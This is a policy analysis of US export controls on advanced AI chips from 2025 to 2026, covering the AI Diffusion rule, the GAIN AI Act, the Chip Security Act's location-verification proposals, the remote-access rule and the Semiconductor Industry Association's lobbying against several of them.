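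SIA's argument about lost sales does not account for any benefit from slowing China's military or its AI development, so even proof of those losses would not show whether the controls are worthwhile. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. A delay may be valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but less so if China uses the time to build a supply chain it controls.

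### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

BIS announced the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had focused on China and countries from which chips might reach it. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers based in 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could import chips with almost no restriction. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to the existing strict controls. The rest of the world, including Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle tier. Each country in this tier had a quota of 790 million TPP for licensed imports, and BIS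 would normally refuse licences beyond it.

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the length keeps the score the same for both. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 TPP. The quota was therefore equal to about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 in a single Memphis data center in late 2024.

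Buyers could avoid the quota in two main ways. They could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data center operators that met strict security standards could also apply for trusted status. A trusted company based in the United States or a close partner country could build in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and less than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A middle-tier government could double its national quota by signing a security agreement with Washington.

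### SIA's objections and the case for the rule

SIA's *Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) complained that the government had rushed out a major change "without any meaningful input from industry" and warned that the rule would hand important markets to competitors. In April, SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2025) set out the case against the rule in detail. SIA again called export controls an important tool for national security, but it wanted officials to check whether foreign companies could supply comparable products in sufficient quantity before restricting American ones.

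Some of SIA's objections were strong. The middle tier included NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia, and the rule gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same quota as Luxembourg. SIA said more than twenty NATO members were in the middle tier, but the published list of close partners shows that there were 19. It also argued that a fixed quota would encourage companies to apply early and order more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors.

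SIA warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire quota, which was quite possible with a limit of 50,000 chips. But the largest American cloud companies were the most likely to win trusted status, which would have let them build outside the quota. SIA also objected to this exemption because it would favor a few large companies over smaller ones.

The most technical complaint was that the diffusion rule could count the same chip against quotas more than once. A chip may cross several borders before anyone can use it, as one company makes the wafer, another packages the chip and a third puts it into a server. SIA gave a hypothetical example in which chips with 0.9 million TPP of computing power used up 2.7 million TPP of quota as they moved between countries. A separate BIS rule made this worse by presuming that many unfinished advanced chips were meant for data centers.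 The problem would have mattered most in places such as Malaysia, which packages many chips and was in the middle tier. Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make most advanced chips, were not subject to quotas. The diffusion rule had an exception for manufacturing, but SIA considered it too narrow because it left out repair and refurbishment.

SIA also said that the small-order exception would soon be out of date, because some members' products had almost quadrupled in TPP in two years. At that rate, 26.9 million TPP would cover about 425 new chips instead of 1,700. But those 425 chips would do as much computing as the original 1,700, so a buyer would be worse off only if its needs were also growing.

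The rule was meant to address two risks that a ban on sales to China could not. Chinese companies were obtaining AI chips through intermediaries in other countries, and developers might build the most powerful AI systems in places with weak security. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, and it gives governments and cloud companies a reason to accept American security standards in return for more chips. BIS said the rule would address "only the starkest risks" and leave most AI technology alone. SIA called this simply incorrect, because the rule also covered older chips and some consumer products.

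The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but proposed tightening it by lowering the small-order limit, since smugglers could split a large purchase among several buyers. Anthropic had its own interest in the rule, as it competes with Chinese AI developers and buys its computing power mainly from large American cloud companies.

The two sides disagreed most about what a customer who was refused American chips would do. SIA expected the customer to buy from China, and cited news reports that Alibaba was promoting its AI services abroad and that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt. SIA's warning was more plausible for the 2030s than for 2025. The reports showed that Chinese companies wanted foreign customers, but not that China had chips to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.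 That would have filled only four of the national quotas, even if every Huawei chip had matched an H100.

### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Kessler told officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would formalize the withdrawal in a later regulation and issue a replacement rule.

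These reasons are close to SIA's. SIA had submitted its comments a month early to give the new administration time to act, and it had quoted President Trump's order on AI against the rule. But BIS did not mention SIA, and many others wanted the same result. Nvidia had attacked the rule publicly, European Union officials had objected to it, and Trump was in the Gulf that week to announce AI deals with countries in the middle tier. The administration also had little attachment to a policy that its predecessor had issued a week before leaving. SIA's detailed list of the rule's faults probably helped, but officials would very likely have dropped the rule anyway.

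## Chip tracking and export bills in Congress, 2025–2026

In May 2025, the month BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion rule, members of Congress introduced a bill to make exported AI chips traceable. Several more chip bills followed over the next year and a half. SIA publicly opposed two of them. It prevailed on one, and by December 2026 it was close to losing on the other.

### Why compute governance needs chipmakers

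*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute governance. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are far easier to track than algorithms or data. A government with good records of those chips could find out who can train the most capable models. It could also steer computing power toward uses it favors, or cut off a developer that broke the rules.

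Chipmakers would have to help with most of this. They know who bought their chips, though not always where the chips went next. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that the company sells to businesses that build its chips into computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Tracking software would have to run on the chips, and AI chips generally accept low-level software only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Congress can compel a company to cooperate, but officials depend on the makers' engineers to explain what a chip can do, which makes it hard for Congress to judge a company's claim that a requirement is impossible.

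Some researchers doubt the whole approach. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better methods get more out of the same hardware. This uncertainty matters less for catching smugglers, since customs officers need to know only where a chip is, but it affects how much a country gains by keeping chips from a rival.

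### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and its other sponsors argued that American startups and universities should not have to wait while chip companies served customers in China. In September 2025 the bill was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the NDAA, the annual defense bill.

Neuffer (2025) set out SIA's objections in a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September. Under the bill, the government would presumptively refuse an export licence unless the seller could certify that no one in the United States wanted the chips. Neuffer argued that any American could delay a sale indefinitely just by expressing interest. Companies make many advanced chips to order, so the months normally needed to make them might count as a backlog. Applicants would also have to publish confidential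 information about prices and customers. According to Neuffer, the bill would extend controls to more than 140 additional countries and to chips that needed no licence, such as those in game consoles.

The objection to the certificate was strong, because a competitor could have blocked a sale without buying anything. Neuffer's claim that the bill would "irreparably harm global demand for U.S. chips" was less convincing. A company with more orders than chips would still be paid for a chip it sold in Texas instead of Shanghai. But companies would have lost sales of chips with few American buyers, a problem Neuffer also raised.

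The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December. Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported the act. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia spent about that much on all its lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less on this bill.

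### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act targets AI chips that leave the United States legally and then end up in China. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. The original bill allowed about six months. The committee's version would require checks only as far as practicable, using methods that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce would choose among the methods.

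One option is inspection, in which auditors visit the approved site and count the chips. Another is attestation, in which a US company or its subsidiary that controls the chips certifies where they are. Neither needs an internet connection or any change to the chip.

The most demanding option is a location signal. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 2,000 km, and the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China.

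Slow equipment or an indirect cable route can only lengthen the round-trip time, so a chip may be closer than it appears but not farther away. A late reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. The bill's supporters say the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, which would require a round trip of less than a millisecond and therefore a nearby server.

The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could have a computer near the server respond in the chip's place. Heim, who helped make the case for compute governance, warned in 2024 that people who physically possess a chip may defeat its protections, and that new protections take years to spread because older chips stay in use.

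#### Is it feasible?

SIA and six other trade associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 July 2025 to oppose the bill. They said nobody had tested location checks on a global scale or against determined adversaries, and that rushing them into chips could create new security flaws. Many data centers keep their computers off the internet, so no signal can reach them. The associations wanted Congress to pay for more enforcement and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study the technology before any mandate.

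The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm answered in *The Chip Security Act* that offline data centers could use inspections or attestation. It also called the demand for testing circular, because companies cannot test a system globally if they refuse to deploy it. Nvidia had said that location software was "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes already ran on its H100 chips. The supporters are right that companies don't need to wait for worldwide proof. However, a prototype on a willing owner's chip does not show that the method would stop a smuggler, so the associations had good reason to ask for adversarial tests. NIST could run those tests during the year that the bill gives Commerce.

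SIA repeated its opposition in early March 2026, when Neuffer rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill would allow inspections and attestation, which involve no on-chip mechanism, so this objection mattered mainly if Commerce required location signals. The committee approved the bill 42–0 later that month.

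In June 2026, companies that develop tracking technology joined the debate with their own letter. They know the technology well, but they would also profit from a mandate.

Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor of the bill, then challenged SIA's claim about feasibility. On 12 November he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately agreed the measures were possible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this account. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

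Nvidia's public actions are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software from foreign neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the software would help "detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia was imposing on some foreign customers much of what SIA, its trade association, had called potentially infeasible. SIA could reply that software on a cooperative customer's servers is easier to build than a system a smuggler cannot defeat, but neither its statement nor the joint letter included any test results.

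Some also criticise the bill as too weak. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, points out that it calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. A smuggler who knew the date of an audit could move the evidence or borrow enough chips to pass the count. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before the chips could connect.

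### Sales to China and the AI exports program

While Congress worked on tighter controls, the Trump administration loosened some of its own. In summer 2025 it reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. A BIS rule in January 2026 let officials consider licences case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

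SIA had long argued for access to the Chinese market, but the new policy brought Nvidia little of it. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the H20 and wants them to use Chinese chips, so US permission to sell does not guarantee buyers.

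SIA had more to gain in other countries. It supported the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and software abroad. It had also advised the White House on the AI Action Plan, published the same month, arguing, as usual, for foreign sales and for support of chip research and production at home. SIA later cited the plan as a reason to reject the GAIN AI Act. But in the plan the administration also told officials to explore location verification with industry, so it did not share SIA's view that tracking should wait.

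### The remote-access rule

Tracking a chip does not stop a customer in another country from using it remotely, a point the associations had made in their July 2025 letter. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, or fly its data there on hard drives, without the chips ever leaving their approved location.

BIS addressed this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that later take on such customers also need a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted the systems that recommend products on shopping sites and posts on social media, because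 it considers them less of a threat.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US companies are exempt from this requirement if they file certain reports. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would.

BIS met some of SIA's old complaints by concentrating on particular customers and countries instead of rationing chips to most of the world. Other complaints apply again, because the rule took effect before the public could comment and the exemption favors American cloud companies over local ones, as the diffusion rule's trusted status did. SIA and others have until mid-January 2027 to file comments. The rule also depends on exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers, including buyers they would prefer to keep.

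### Three bills in the 2027 defense bill

By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, comes from Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act. It would bar companies for at least 18 months from selling China and certain other countries any chip as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal reports that the bill also covers remote access, which would put limits like those in the November rule into law and make them harder for a later administration to drop.

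The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, and would restrict sales and servicing by foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. SIA has complained for years that foreign companies could make sales that US controls prohibited American companies from making. The MATCH Act would address this by tightening the foreign rules, while SIA has usually wanted Washington to hold back until its allies agreed.

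Senator Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move to include all three measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

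Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) thought a scandal at Nvidia had made Congress more likely to act on the measures. News reports said that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, and that she was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe that she was an agent or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

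On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. His was the last approval the leaders needed. The same day Huang conceded at Scott's hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal reports that Bloomberg expected the final text within days. As of 4 December none of the three measures was law, because both chambers still had to pass the defense bill and Trump had to sign it.

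### The charge that SIA weakens controls

Supporters of tighter controls accuse the chip industry of putting sales ahead of security. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm calls the associations' request for more study a delaying tactic, and quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Rehman assumes that pressure from SIA lengthened the Chip Security Act's deadlines, but offers no evidence. Members of Congress direct most of their anger at Nvidia. In her opening statement at the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

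The end of the GAIN AI Act and the longer deadlines are consistent with the charge that SIA controls the policy, although lawmakers may have extended the deadlines simply because the technology was new. The committee's unanimous vote for chip tracking is evidence against the charge, because it came less than four weeks after SIA publicly opposed the bill and before the scandal gave members another reason to defy the industry. The remote-access rule is also hard to reconcile with the charge, unless SIA wanted the rule.

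SIA's influence is hard to separate from Nvidia's because they usually want the same thing. Both opposed the GAIN AI Act, but Nvidia had the larger lobbying budget and Huang had a close relationship with Trump. SIA probably helped by showing that Nvidia was not alone in objecting. SIA's complaint about game consoles, for example, mattered to AMD, which designs the main processors for the PlayStation and the Xbox.

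Chip tracking is more revealing because SIA and Nvidia seem to have differed on it. If Foster is right, Nvidia was privately calling the measures feasible while its trade association publicly doubted them. A company can use an association this way to oppose a rule without defending the position itself. But SIA may have been speaking for members with less money and engineering staff than Nvidia, and Foster's account is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

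The MATCH Act would divide members in another way. Micron competes with Chinese memory makers that need imported machines to expand, so it could gain from tighter equipment controls. But it also has reason to fear retaliation, since Beijing barred its chips from critical Chinese infrastructure in 2023. Nvidia and AMD have less to gain from tool restrictions and are more exposed to a ban on selling their best chips. Texas Instruments sells mostly analog chips, which the AI chip bills barely affect, but it too has Chinese customers who could turn to other suppliers if the dispute worsens.
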